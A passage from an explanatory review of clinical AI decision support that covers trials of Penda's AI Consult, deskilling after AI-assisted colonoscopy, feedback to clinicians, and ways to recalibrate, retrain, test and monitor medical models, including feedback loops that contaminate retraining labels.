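In the later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and found no significant difference in treatment failure. They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. The trial had more independent funding, from the Gates Foundation, although OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool.

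Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

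Many clinicians did not act fully on the alerts. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered 716 of these responses unjustified.

Coaching may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In the earlier one, Penda's managers and selected colleagues coached clinicians who left red alerts unresolved. Before the coaching began, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended. Unless it kept clinicians in the same groups, some of those without AI Consult had recently used the tool and may have remembered what they learned.

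### When a warning overturns a right answer

A warning can also lead a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis, as the experiments with wrong advice showed. The harmful recommendations that reached patients' notes in Kenya came from an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. The same review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), found that the tool's advice led clinicians to remove all the risk in their original notes in 118 of 1,469 visits, while 67 visits ended with a harmful recommendation in the notes.

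Clinicians who agree with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, as most did in the lung pathology trial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) allowed for this by running an AI assistant even when doctors could not see its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of cases if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. This 17-percentage-point difference could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

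Whether warnings do more good than harm depends on how often the clinicians who receive them are wrong. Suppose clinicians correct half of the real errors that a model points out, and abandon a correct diagnosis after one in ten false warnings. If 46 of 100 warnings concern real errors, clinicians will fix 23 errors and change about 5 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. If only 5 of the 100 concern real errors, they will fix two or three and introduce nine or ten. A tool that helps a busy clinic with many errors could therefore do harm in a specialist department with few.

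### What a warning should show

Clinicians should be able to check a warning in a few seconds. AI Consult gives a reason for the colour and suggests an action. A good alert for a feverish infant might read, "Oxygen saturation 88%. Breathing rate not recorded. Measure both before discharge." The clinician can see which entry caused the alert and what is missing, and can resolve it by examining the child. An alert that read only "Possible pneumonia, high risk" would give her no specific finding to check.

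The warning should also reflect what the clinician has already written and what the clinic can do. One Penda clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything. Other clinicians wanted the tool to suggest drugs available locally. During testing, Penda removed the tool's requests for tests its clinics did not offer.

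Once a hospital has adjudicated enough earlier warnings, it can include in each new one how often warnings of that type proved right. A clinician who reads "Correct in 4 of the last 50 cases" has reason not to give up a well-founded diagnosis too easily. She should be able to keep her diagnosis with one click, and the software should save her original entry.

### Searching finished cases

A search of finished cases cannot prevent the original error, but unlike a warning, it can use later test results and a slower model. A reviewer also sees the flag before the clinician does, so a false alarm takes up the reviewer's time but does not put a correct diagnosis at risk.

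Penda's study gives an idea of how many errors a search of written records can find. The physician raters found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits whose final alert for the diagnosis was red, compared with 35.3% for yellow and 20.5% for green. Only about one visit in ten seems to have ended in red, judging by the widths of the paper's confidence intervals, so a search limited to those visits would have found about a sixth of all diagnostic errors. The alert's colour was not useful for finding errors in ordering tests.

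Findings on images are easier to confirm. For example, one search for lung clots on heart scans found ten missed clots and raised only five false alarms.

Before the search begins, a hospital should decide how it will recall patients, because it has to act on what it finds. A specialist first confirms the finding, so that false alarms don't frighten anyone. Someone then checks whether another doctor has already treated the patient. If not, a named doctor contacts the patient and explains that a review found something the first reading had missed. For something as dangerous as a clot, the doctor does this on the same day. An old clot may have dissolved, so the patient needs a fresh assessment before treatment. The hospital should start with recent cases and search no more cases than it can follow up.

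A hospital that runs a model in the background needs someone to read its most urgent outputs the same day, because delay can be fatal. In the group whose clinicians were not shown alerts, Penda's software still generated several red alerts for a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who later died. Penda reviewed the case and concluded that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them.

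### Loss of skill and the colonoscopy study

Penda's clinicians improved their first drafts while using AI, but help from AI can leave clinicians less able to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

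Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI program to mark suspected growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the program and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

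The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the program. Any other change that winter, in staffing or in the patients referred, could have contributed to the drop in detection. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change. Doctors averaged only 42 examinations without AI before the program was introduced and 34 after, too few to show which doctors' skills had declined.

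The published replies disagreed about what the result meant. Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed to an eye-tracking study in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less over the bowel wall, and worried that trainees would never learn to search properly. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably takes over one task. They thought this was dangerous only if the hospital failed to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

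In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, an expert asked whether lost skill matters if AI finds more cancers overall. In two randomised trials described by Sánchez, similar programs raised the adenoma detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. But Budzyń and colleagues noted in their reply that doctors in such trials also examine patients without AI. If using the program makes them less attentive when they work without it, the comparison will exaggerate its benefit.

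They called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials. Sánchez searched for evidence until August 2026 but still based the skill-loss finding on this one before-and-after study, and concluded that the size and duration of the effect were unknown. Hospitals should measure the risk without assuming that every AI tool reduces detection by six points.

AI Consult gives feedback after the clinician has written something, while the colonoscopy program marks growths as the doctor searches for them. This difference may help explain why the two studies suggest opposite effects, but neither study tested that explanation.

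### Feedback that clinicians can accept

Penda's coaching shows how easy it is to give clinicians the wrong kind of feedback. Managers told each clinician what share of her visits ended with an unresolved red alert and how she ranked among her colleagues. The rankings surprised many of them, and most of the group improved. But the clinicians with the highest rates of unresolved alerts got worse towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had stopped engaging.

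This rate measures disagreement with a model. The physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left red for diagnosis, so a careful clinician could rank badly because she correctly disagreed with the model. A hospital can ask her what she saw before a case is adjudicated, but it should tell her that she made an error only after adjudication has confirmed it.

Clinicians should get feedback while they still remember the case, preferably within days. If the correct answer depends on a biopsy or a later diagnosis, the feedback should include the original images or notes and separate what was visible at the time from what became clear afterwards. Otherwise clinicians may learn only that they were unlucky. They should also hear about cases in which they were right and the AI model was wrong, because clinicians who hear only about their own errors may start to defer to the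 model.

The message should go only to the clinician, from a colleague who does not decide her pay or contract. Clinicians who expect punishment will stop submitting cases and may write fewer honest notes. The hospital should state in advance which rare cases, such as working while drunk, go to a disciplinary process instead. It should also find out whether courts can obtain the review records. The department can discuss the case without names, as in peer learning. Penda's training sessions similarly discussed visits in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care.

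Measuring a clinician's error rate, like measuring catch rates for planted errors, takes far more cases than most hospitals review. To reliably tell a clinician who errs in 20% of visits from one who errs in 30%, a hospital would need to review about 290 visits for each. Penda's clinicians each contributed about 400 visits over eleven weeks, so reviewers would have had to read most of them. The rate of unresolved alerts is not an error rate, though hospitals may be tempted to use it because software can easily count the alerts in all 400 visits. Until a hospital has enough confirmed cases, it should show clinicians their individual errors and report rates only for the department.

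## Turning confirmed corrections into a better model

A confirmed correction shows that an output was wrong, but not what to change. In the head scan example, the program gave the thin bleed a score of 0.31, below its alert threshold of 0.50. The model may be poor at finding such bleeds, the threshold may be too high, or the hospital may have sent unsuitable images, since the record shows only 5 mm slices. Retraining takes longest and can introduce new errors, so the hospital should first check whether a smaller change would be enough.

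### Finding the fault

| Where the fault lies | Typical sign | Smallest sufficient change | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Errors cluster on one scanner, file format or missing field | Repair the data feed | A few failed cases with their saved inputs |
| Interface | The output was right, but the clinician overlooked it or saw it too late | Change the display or the timing | Software logs and users' comments |
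| User's training | The tool works as designed, but the user expects something else | Explain the tool | Users' comments |
| Prompt | A language model repeats one kind of mistake although its input holds the right answer | Rewrite the instructions | Dozens of failed cases, plus some it got right |
| Threshold | Missed cases score just below the cut-off | Move the cut-off | Scores and confirmed diagnoses from a random sample |
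| Calibration | The model ranks patients well, but its stated risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate | Often 1,000 to 2,000 recent outcomes |
| Model | The model ranks patients badly, or misses one type of case at any sensible threshold | Retrain | Usually thousands of labelled cases, including ordinary ones |

Some of these checks are quick if the hospital has saved the inputs. For example, it can run the same version of the program on thinner slices of the same scan. If the program now flags the bleed, the hospital only has to send thin slices in future. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, give a similar example from eye care. They exported one retinal scan in three file formats. A model that outlines structures in the eye was correct on one format and made mistakes on the other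 two, although the images differed only subtly.

If thinner slices make no difference, a lower threshold would still catch this bleed, but the hospital needs to know how many clear scans it would also flag. Suppose 20 of 50 missed bleeds scored between 0.30 and 0.50, and so did 600 clear scans. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 would catch 20 more bleeds and add 600 false alarms, or 30 for each extra bleed. The hospital can count those clear scans only if it also logged the outputs that nobody disputed.

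Other faults become visible only across many patients. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish three changes that can degrade a model. The patients may change, for example when a hospital starts treating younger people; the disease may become more or less common; or the same findings may come to mean something different, as when a new guideline changes the definition of a disease. Ong and colleagues argue that the remedy depends less on the source of the change than on how, and how badly, the model now fails.

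A hospital that uses a locked commercial program can usually change only the data feed, the workflow and sometimes the threshold. It has to report other faults to the manufacturer.

### Recalibrating before retraining

Recalibration adjusts every stated risk with the same simple formula. It works on the log-odds of a risk p, which are ln(p / (1 − p)):

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept, a, raises or lowers all the risks. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model developed where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used where 20% do. If patients with sepsis otherwise look the same in both places, the odds of sepsis are 2.25 times as high, so a is ln 2.25, or 0.81, and b stays at 1. A stated risk of 10% becomes 20%, and 40% becomes 60%.

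The slope, b, corrects risks that are too extreme or not extreme enough. With b = 0.5 and a = 0, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75%, and one of 10% becomes 25%.

As long as b is positive, neither adjustment changes the order of the patients, so AUC stays the same. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* shows this with a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Adjusting the intercept corrected a large underestimate of the average risk, and adjusting the slope as well corrected the spread of the predicted risks, but the model ranked patients no better than before.

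In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how much data each kind of update needs. They built a score from 14 answers in a 2015 survey of American school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The score's AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

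Refitting the whole score on 250 newly labelled students, about 25 of whom would have reported a suicide attempt, lowered its AUC by about 0.04. Adjusting only the intercept worked better in all 50 repetitions. This adjustment met the researchers' target for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 students, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. A hospital may need many more patients if the condition is rarer, because 1,000 patients would include only about ten cases if it affects 1% of them.

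According to *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, if a model still ranks patients well by risk, simple recalibration can often correct its predicted risks about as well as more complex methods. If the ranking is poor, the developer has to re-estimate how much weight each predictor gets. *Learning from drops* adds that the developer can also include new predictors if any have become available.

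An image-reading program that misses thin bleeds along the tentorium has to be retrained, because recalibration cannot make it recognise them. The developer needs labelled scans of such bleeds and a larger number of ordinary scans. A program retrained only on missed bleeds would learn to flag nearly every scan.

### Teaching a language model from corrections

Suppose a clinician adds a missing blood thinner to a drafted discharge summary. The simplest way to reuse this correction is to store the patient's notes with the corrected summary. When a similar patient is discharged, the software finds the stored example and includes it in the prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the hospital can remove a bad example at once.

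An approved rule is more general, such as "When the medication list includes a blood thinner, name it in the summary." *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested such rules on customer-service tasks in banking. After a failed task, the memory software showed the model the correct sequence of actions, and the model wrote a when-then rule to look up later. One model's success rate rose to 2.6 times its starting level, compared with 1.6 times when it was told only whether it had succeeded. Each task came up four times, so part of the gain may come from remembering the same task. The three researchers also work for the company that makes the software. Nobody approved the rules in this test, but a hospital should have a clinician approve each one, because a bad rule affects every patient it matches.

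Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model to produce the corrected summary. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, found that this can be dangerous, estimating from 30,000 patient encounters in which software had drafted a note from the conversation that more than 45% of the edited notes contained something the model's input did not support. If a clinician adds a potassium result she saw on another screen, a model trained to reproduce her note learns to write down results it has never received.

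Jeong and colleagues therefore split each edited note into separate changes and undid those that the input did not support or that reflected only personal style. Because real edits are not public, they tested the method on simulated edits to summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. Fine-tuning on the raw edits made the models produce more unsupported information, but filtering the edits first largely avoided this and kept much of the improvement. Most of the authors have ties to Abridge, which sells note-drafting software.

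Preference training also uses the rejected draft. The developer gives the model pairs of original and corrected drafts and adjusts the weights to make the corrected version more likely relative to the original. The preference model for overrides is based on the same idea. Preference training suits matters of degree, such as how much detail a summary needs, but the developer has to know which draft is better.

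Li (2026), in *A Framework for Automatic Failure Mining and Continuous Improvement*, tried to improve models without that knowledge. Software searched a model's answers to questions about patient records for probable mistakes and estimated which alternative answer was better. Preference training on these estimates did not reliably improve performance. When Li fine-tuned on the correct answers to the selected questions, one model's share of exactly right answers rose from 7.2% to 15.3%. Automatic searches can therefore help a hospital choose which cases to correct, but someone still has to supply the right answers.

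### Corrections that become programs

In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) turned corrections into short programs. Their system, FD-SCoPE, answers questions about a table of 159 records of cancer immunotherapy trials. Some answers are only implied by the table. For example, a record might list all the drugs in a treatment when the user wants to know which platinum drug it included. The system selects the relevant trials with a database query, then works out the missing value for each.

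When an expert corrects these values, the software groups the corrections by type of question and source column. A language model then writes a program that reproduces them. If there are at least six different values, the software normally holds back 30% of them and accepts the program only if it matches at least 90% of the values used to write it and at least 90% of those held back. The accepted program then answers later questions of that type.

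The researchers tested this with 1,500 questions of 31 types. They used 299 for corrections and kept 1,201 for the test. From the corrections, the system produced 24 programs and stored 72 approved queries. F1, a score that falls when the system returns wrong values or omits right ones, rose from 77.9% to 84.9% on the test questions. The share of questions with every row correct rose from 67.1% to 75.8%. To check that the system had not just memorised answers, the researchers also drew corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%.

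The gains were uneven. F1 rose from 21% to 93% for questions about dosing schedules but hardly changed for 20 of the 31 question types. For 17 questions about one class of cancer drug, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a program learned for a similar type of question. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve every learned rule. But an expert might have found nothing wrong with this program, since the mistake was applying it to the wrong type of question. Rerunning the 17 questions, which the system had previously answered correctly, would have exposed the problem.

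No clinician used the system in this study. The researchers supplied reference answers in place of expert corrections, so the corrections were consistent. The study shows that the system can reuse good corrections, but it did not test how well the system handles mistaken ones or whether clinicians would take the trouble to make corrections.

FD-SCoPE also stores approved examples. In a separate test on 300 questions about information recorded in the table, it answered 62% exactly right with its full collection of examples and 56% without it. Collections a tenth to half the full size gave little benefit, so a hospital that has just started storing corrections may see no improvement for a while.

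### Hyperscribe

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe a correction process for Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical product in clinical use. The software transcribes the audio of a consultation, picks out instructions such as a new prescription, fills in the details and creates entries in the patient's record. It can log every step, so developers can see where an error began.

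Clinicians volunteered 107 comments between September and December 2025. The most common complaint, in 42 comments, was that Hyperscribe had failed to create proper entries, often because the treatment plan was too short. Clinicians also commented on the controls (22 comments), the level of detail (18), and statements attributed to the wrong speaker (8). They praised the system in 26 comments.

Hyperscribe once recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The developers traced the error to a prompt with vague instructions about speakers, rewrote it, and switched to a transcription service that was better at telling voices apart. Such complaints then fell to two. Many comments did not require a software change. The outcomes listed in the paper include six changes to prompts or code, seven explanations to customers of how the system worked, and four requests for customised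 settings.

Over the same period, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share with praise rose from 14% to 45%.

To compare versions of Hyperscribe, 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring rubrics, two for each of 823 cases. Each rubric is a weighted list of what a good note of the consultation should contain. The researchers accepted a rubric only if, in every scoring run, the note the clinician considered best scored higher than the one she considered worst. Each version then produced ten notes per case, and a language model scored them.

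| Version | Main change | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting version | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | More structured data | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Instructions detected section by section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Newer foundation models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simpler steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

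The clinicians spent 919 hours on this work, including training. Producing and scoring the notes cost about $3,600 per version.

The median rose from 84% to about 95%, but all of the increase came with version 5, when the developers switched to newer foundation models, the general-purpose language models that Hyperscribe runs on. The three earlier changes to prompts and structure did not raise the median. Shah and colleagues accept that the newer models probably contributed more than those changes. The scores therefore do not show that clinicians' corrections made Hyperscribe better.

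The fall in specific complaints after specific fixes is better evidence, but it rests on few comments. Shah and colleagues note that the comments may come mainly from enthusiastic users, and clinicians who had given up on the product would not have commented. Canvas Medical funded the study, and Shah and colleagues are either the company's employees or contractors, or clinicians who wrote rubrics for the study.

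The scoring system was still useful for testing whether a change did harm. It showed that smaller models could handle the simpler steps without a measurable loss of quality, which cut running costs by an estimated 20% to 30%. But it could not detect faults in the controls, such as one clinician's complaint that she had to resume a paused recording before she could stop it. Hospitals also need users' comments to find such faults.

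### How an update can make a model worse

A model can learn from corrections that are wrong. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, warns against changing a model after a single correction, because the clinician may be mistaken and the change can affect more than the part of the image she edited. He suggests that a system keep what it learned from a correction for later cases only if other readers reproduce that correction.

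Even correct feedback can come from too few people. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) reports that 28 clinicians, or 13.5% of the group, edited AI drafts far more heavily than the rest. They made an average net change of 142 clinical terms, compared with 19 for the 175 moderate editors. If both groups wrote similar numbers of notes per clinician, the 28 would account for more of the change than the 175. A model trained on all the edits would learn these few clinicians' habits. The developer can prevent this by limiting how many corrections from each clinician are used in training.

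Guan and colleagues explain that training a model on new cases can make it worse at older ones, including those involving rare diseases or particular groups of patients. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing old cases into the new training data or by keeping part of the model fixed.

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to retrain a model that predicts which weeks will bring frequent episodes of very high blood sugar. The data came from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, divided into six consecutive batches. Average AUC was 0.64 to 0.65 when the model was retrained on all earlier batches and 0.60 to 0.61 when it was retrained on only the latest. A random sample of all earlier batches, about as large as one batch, also gave 0.64 to 0.65, so the amount of data does not explain the difference, and data from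 patients in the older batches were still useful.

An update can improve a model's average performance while making it worse for a subgroup. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients with a disease belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority, and the old version of the model finds 85% of the patients in each group. The new version finds 88% in the majority and 70% in the minority. Overall sensitivity rises from 85% to 86.2%, but the number of minority patients missed doubles from 15 to 30.

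Bilionis and colleagues report that retraining on only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups, but their averages support this only for age. The average difference in sensitivity between older and younger participants was 17 percentage points with the latest batch and 12 with all earlier data. Between the sexes, it was 13 points with the latest batch and 16 with all earlier data. A hospital therefore has to check each group separately instead of assuming that one retraining method is fairer.

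Patients can also switch categories even when overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose two versions of a model each classify 900 of 1,000 patients correctly. If the new version corrects 40 of the old one's errors and makes 40 new ones, 80 patients change category. A patient might start or stop treatment without any change in her health, and clinicians who have learned where the old version fails will not know where to expect the new errors.

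In the diabetes study, up to 7% of predictions flipped between consecutive versions. Unstable predictions were more common among participants from lower-income households (5.4%) than among those from higher-income ones (3.6%), but with so few participants the difference amounts to a few people.

A hospital may face this problem even if it hasn't updated anything. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam when researchers asked the same questions several months later. Hospitals that use a model over the internet should ask the supplier to keep the version fixed and announce changes in advance.

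### Testing and releasing a new version

The hospital or manufacturer should reserve a test set before retraining starts. It should be a random sample of recent patients, none of whom appears in the training data, not even through a different scan. The developers should not see the results until they have finished the new version. If they repeatedly adjust a model after seeing its score on the same test set, the score will start to exaggerate how well the model performs on new patients. The hospital therefore needs to add new cases regularly and retire old ones.

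The hospital should put past errors in a separate regression test, which checks whether the new version fixes known faults without bringing back old ones. It should keep some confirmed corrections out of the training data for this test, since a model may memorise those it was trained on. A test made up only of the old version's errors cannot show which version is better overall, because the old version scores zero on it and any new version will look at least as good. The regression test should therefore also include cases that the old version got right, such as the 17 questions on which FD-SCoPE failed after learning.

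Subgroup checks are unreliable when they include too few patients. If a subgroup includes 20 patients with the disease and the new version finds 18, its true sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The hospital can collect more cases from small groups or watch those groups more closely after release. It should not report that a group is safe just because a small test found no significant difference.

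A version that passes these tests can then run on the same live cases as the old one, while clinicians see only the old version's output. This can reveal faults that a stored test set would miss, such as a field that is empty in the live system. It also shows which patients would change category. If 200 of 10,000 scans (2%) change category, reviewers can adjudicate all 200, along with a random sample of the rest. As with any model that runs in the background, someone should read its urgent findings the same day.

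The hospital should then release the new version in one department or at one site first, and tell clinicians what has changed. It should keep the old version ready to use, with its threshold and prompts, and decide in advance what will trigger a switch back and who can order it at night.

The hospital could set a rollback rule to restore the old version if the new one misses 18 or more of the first 100 confirmed bleeds. This rule has only a 1% chance of triggering by mistake if the true miss rate is 10%, and a 73% chance of triggering if the rate has doubled to 20%. But the Stockholm hospital would need almost three months to collect 100 bleeds, so it also needs faster signals. Guan and colleagues describe monitoring a model's outputs without waiting for diagnoses. If a program that normally flags 5% of scans suddenly flags 15%, the hospital can suspend the new version that day and investigate.

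### Periodic updates or continuous learning

A model that learns continuously would change after each correction, or each small batch of them, instead of at scheduled releases. The main argument against this is that the tests above need a fixed version, and a model that changes every day will change again before the hospital can finish testing it. It also becomes hard to tell which correction caused a new error, and a mistaken correction affects patients before anyone has reviewed it. Zhu argues that being able to reverse a change matters more than making it quickly.

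More frequent updates may also bring little benefit. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital in Western Australia will admit. They trained it on visits from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023.

| | AUC | Average error in beds per day |
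|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.875 | 7.4 |
| Retraining every six months | 0.893 | 4.0 |
| Retraining every three months | 0.892 | 4.5 |

The differences between the two retraining schedules were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers did not test longer intervals, so yearly retraining might have worked just as well. Both retrained models still became less accurate at predicting beds over the six years. Williams and colleagues suggest that recent changes had too little influence on the models because each retraining used all the earlier data. Older data helped in the diabetes study, so developers have to test how much of it to keep.

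A hospital can also update a model when monitoring shows a need instead of on a fixed schedule. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, monitoring led the researchers to retrain the model once and recalibrate it twice. The model updated this way predicted risk more accurately than the original model or one retrained every year.

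Periodic updates leave known errors in use until the next version. At the rate seen in Geneva, the program would miss about seven thin subdural bleeds a month in a department that performs 800 head scans a month. Over a six-month wait for the next version, radiologists would have to catch about 42 such bleeds without its help. Ong and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained by continual learning generalised better than those fine-tuned occasionally, and both did better than a locked model.

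The hospital can prevent much of this harm without continuous learning by acting on a known error before the model changes. Besides warning radiologists to check the tentorium, it can lower the threshold if the extra false alarms are acceptable, or stop using the program for patients for whom it works poorly. With a language model, it can add an approved rule within days. These changes also need testing, but the hospital can undo them quickly. If an error is dangerous and none of these measures contains it, the hospital should switch the program off until the manufacturer has fixed the error.

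## Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

A retrained model learns from the outcomes in a hospital's records, but the model already in use may have changed some of those outcomes. Suppose a model warns that a patient will deteriorate, the team treats her in time, and she recovers. The record shows an alert followed by no deterioration, as it would after a false alarm. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) call this a label inversion in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*.

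A wrong prediction can also make itself look right. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to write "sepsis" in the chart of a patient with a harmless fever, the false alarm will look like a correct prediction in the record. Both cases are examples of contamination, a change in recorded outcomes that the model itself caused. Contamination misleads a model later trained on those outcomes.

Treatment has little effect on the training labels for programs that read scans, because it cannot remove a bleed from a scan that already exists. The labels can still be wrong if the hospital takes them from reports by radiologists who accepted the program's false flags. A reviewer who re-reads the scan without seeing the program's output can correct such a label. Review helps much less with a risk score, because a panel can confirm that a patient did not deteriorate but can only guess whether she would have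 done so without the alert.

### Successful alerts that look like false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients would deteriorate under usual care. A model flags 2,000 patients, including 700 of the 1,000 who would deteriorate. The table shows what the hospital records if treatment after an alert prevents deterioration in none, 10% or 50% of those 700.

| | Saves none | Saves 10% | Saves 50% |
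|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded deteriorations | 1,000 | 930 | 650 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 700 | 630 | 350 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 70% | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 35% | 31.5% | 17.5% |

The model is the same in all three columns, but its figures are worst where it does the most good. A manager who judged it by these figures might switch it off.

Retraining on these records can undo the benefit. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain combination of vital signs deteriorate under usual care, and alerts reduce this to 20%. A model retrained on the new records will estimate their risk at 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, the new version will raise no alert for these patients, so they will receive usual care and their rate of deterioration will rise back to 40%.

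### Predictions that make themselves true

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates an extreme version of the second problem, in which a model predicts which intensive-care patients will die. In this scenario, if doctors believe a false prediction of death, they give the patient palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. A false prediction of survival doesn't change the outcome, because the patient receives treatment and still dies.

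The researchers used 31,269 real intensive-care records, with a death rate of about 10%, and repeated these steps:

1. The model predicts death or survival for each patient in a new batch.
2. When it predicts death for a patient who survived, the software may change the recorded outcome to death. The probability of this change represents the clinicians' trust in the model. At full trust, the software changes every such record.
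3. The researchers update the model with the altered records.
4. They reset the decision threshold so that the model flags a fixed share of recorded survivors, such as 20%.
5. They test the model on separate patients whose records are unaltered.

In one test, the false positive rate (the share of real survivors that the model flags) kept rising over 50 updates while AUC stayed level.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive, and the model flags 180 (20%) of those 900. At full trust, all 180 are recorded as deaths, leaving 720 recorded survivors. To flag 20% of those, the hospital lowers the threshold until the model flags another 144. The model now flags 324 (36%) of the 900 who would survive, although the rate calculated from the records is still 20%. The AUC is unchanged because the model still ranks the patients in the same order.

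If clinicians believed only half of the false predictions, the rate in this example would reach 28% instead of 36%. Adam and colleagues also found that lower trust slowed the rise. The clinicians' own rate of false predictions mattered much less than the model's.

Another simulation included clinicians who lost trust in the model as its false positive rate rose. Their loss of trust slowed the damage with one type of model but not with another. The second model's false positive rate fell on the original training data even as the model got worse on new patients. The simulated clinicians judged it by the original data, so they kept trusting it. Real clinicians could be misled more easily, because they would see patients die as predicted.

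Updates that used only the newest records did the most damage, while keeping the original training data in every update slowed the rise. Refitting the model on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it after a change of record system. A model trained on data up to 1997 and then left unchanged did worse than one updated every year on clean records, but better than one updated every year on altered records.

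Adam and colleagues then tried filtering the records before each update. Removing the records of every patient for whom the model had predicted death worked best, and did almost as well as removing exactly the altered records. Randomly removing enough recorded deaths to offset the rise in the death rate was nearly as good. Removing the deaths that the model had predicted with the least confidence was worse than removing deaths at random. These rankings may not hold elsewhere, because on these data the best filter improved AUC even when no records had been altered.

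The researchers describe their scenario as a worst case. Most alerts lead to more care, and a false prediction of death will rarely cause one. The risk is more realistic when the outcome depends on a clinician's decision. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient if a model has already labelled her as high risk.

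Adam and colleagues suggest detecting this kind of contamination by watching for a rise in the share of recorded events that the model had predicted. But successful alerts lower the same share, so the two kinds of contamination can offset each other and go undetected. In the ward example, suppose treatment prevents deterioration in 70 flagged patients and clinicians wrongly record a deterioration in 70 others who were also flagged. Although 140 of the labels are misleading, the records will show 1,000 deteriorations, 700 of them flagged, just as if the model had changed nothing.

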